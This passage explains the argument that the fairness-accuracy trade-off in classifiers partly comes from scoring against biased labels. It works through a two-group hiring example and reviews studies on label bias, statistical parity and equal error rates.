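Some researchers conclude that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is partly an artefact of scoring models against biased labels. The argument is simplest for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose each of two groups has 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and the qualified people are exactly those with good CVs. The records are correct for group A but wrongly mark 30 of the 50 qualified people in group B as unqualified. Because most people in B with good CVs are recorded as unqualified, the classifier that best fits the records rejects everyone in B. It makes 20 errors on the records and 50 in reality. The best classifier that satisfies parity accepts everyone with a good CV, which gives 30 errors on the records but none in reality.

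Blum and Stangl studied a related condition called equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among people with a positive outcome. They proved in 2020 that training on biased records under this condition can recover the classifier that is most accurate on the true outcomes. The result requires, among other conditions, that the two groups have equal true rates of positive outcomes and that the bias is not too severe. Dutta and colleagues argued in the same year that there always exist ideal distributions on which the best classifier is both fair and accurate, even if the given data show a trade-off. In 2019, Wick, Panda and Tristan had added known amounts of bias to data and found that the tension between fairness and accuracy disappeared when they scored models against the unbiased labels.

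However, these results depend on the true outcomes, which we cannot determine from biased records. If the records in the example were right and only 20 people in group B were qualified, the classifier that satisfies parity would wrongly accept 30 people. Dutta and colleagues prove that suitable ideal distributions exist, but not that the real population follows one of them. The same objection applies to treating the records as correct, which is also an assumption about c.

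*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested classifiers while relabelling a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive records as negative. When all of them were relabelled, a logistic regression's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases, fell from 0.67 to 0.55 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. On the crime data it fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, which is within the error bars. The damage from biased labels evidently varies between datasets, but the experiment treats the original labels as unbiased, so it does not settle the dispute over whether they are.

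*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that researchers have improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. Much of this literature defines fairness as equal error rates, which better data can bring about without making predictions independent of the group. Better data can, however, increase the accuracy lost by requiring statistical parity. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) similarly argues that conditions requiring independence from the group tend to reduce accuracy when the groups' base rates differ, while equal error rates and some causal conditions often reduce it little or not at all.

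Salary records alone therefore cannot show whether parity makes an employer's predictions more or less accurate. A second measure of the same work, such as output or sales, could show how much of the recorded gap is bias, if the same discrimination did not affect that measure too.
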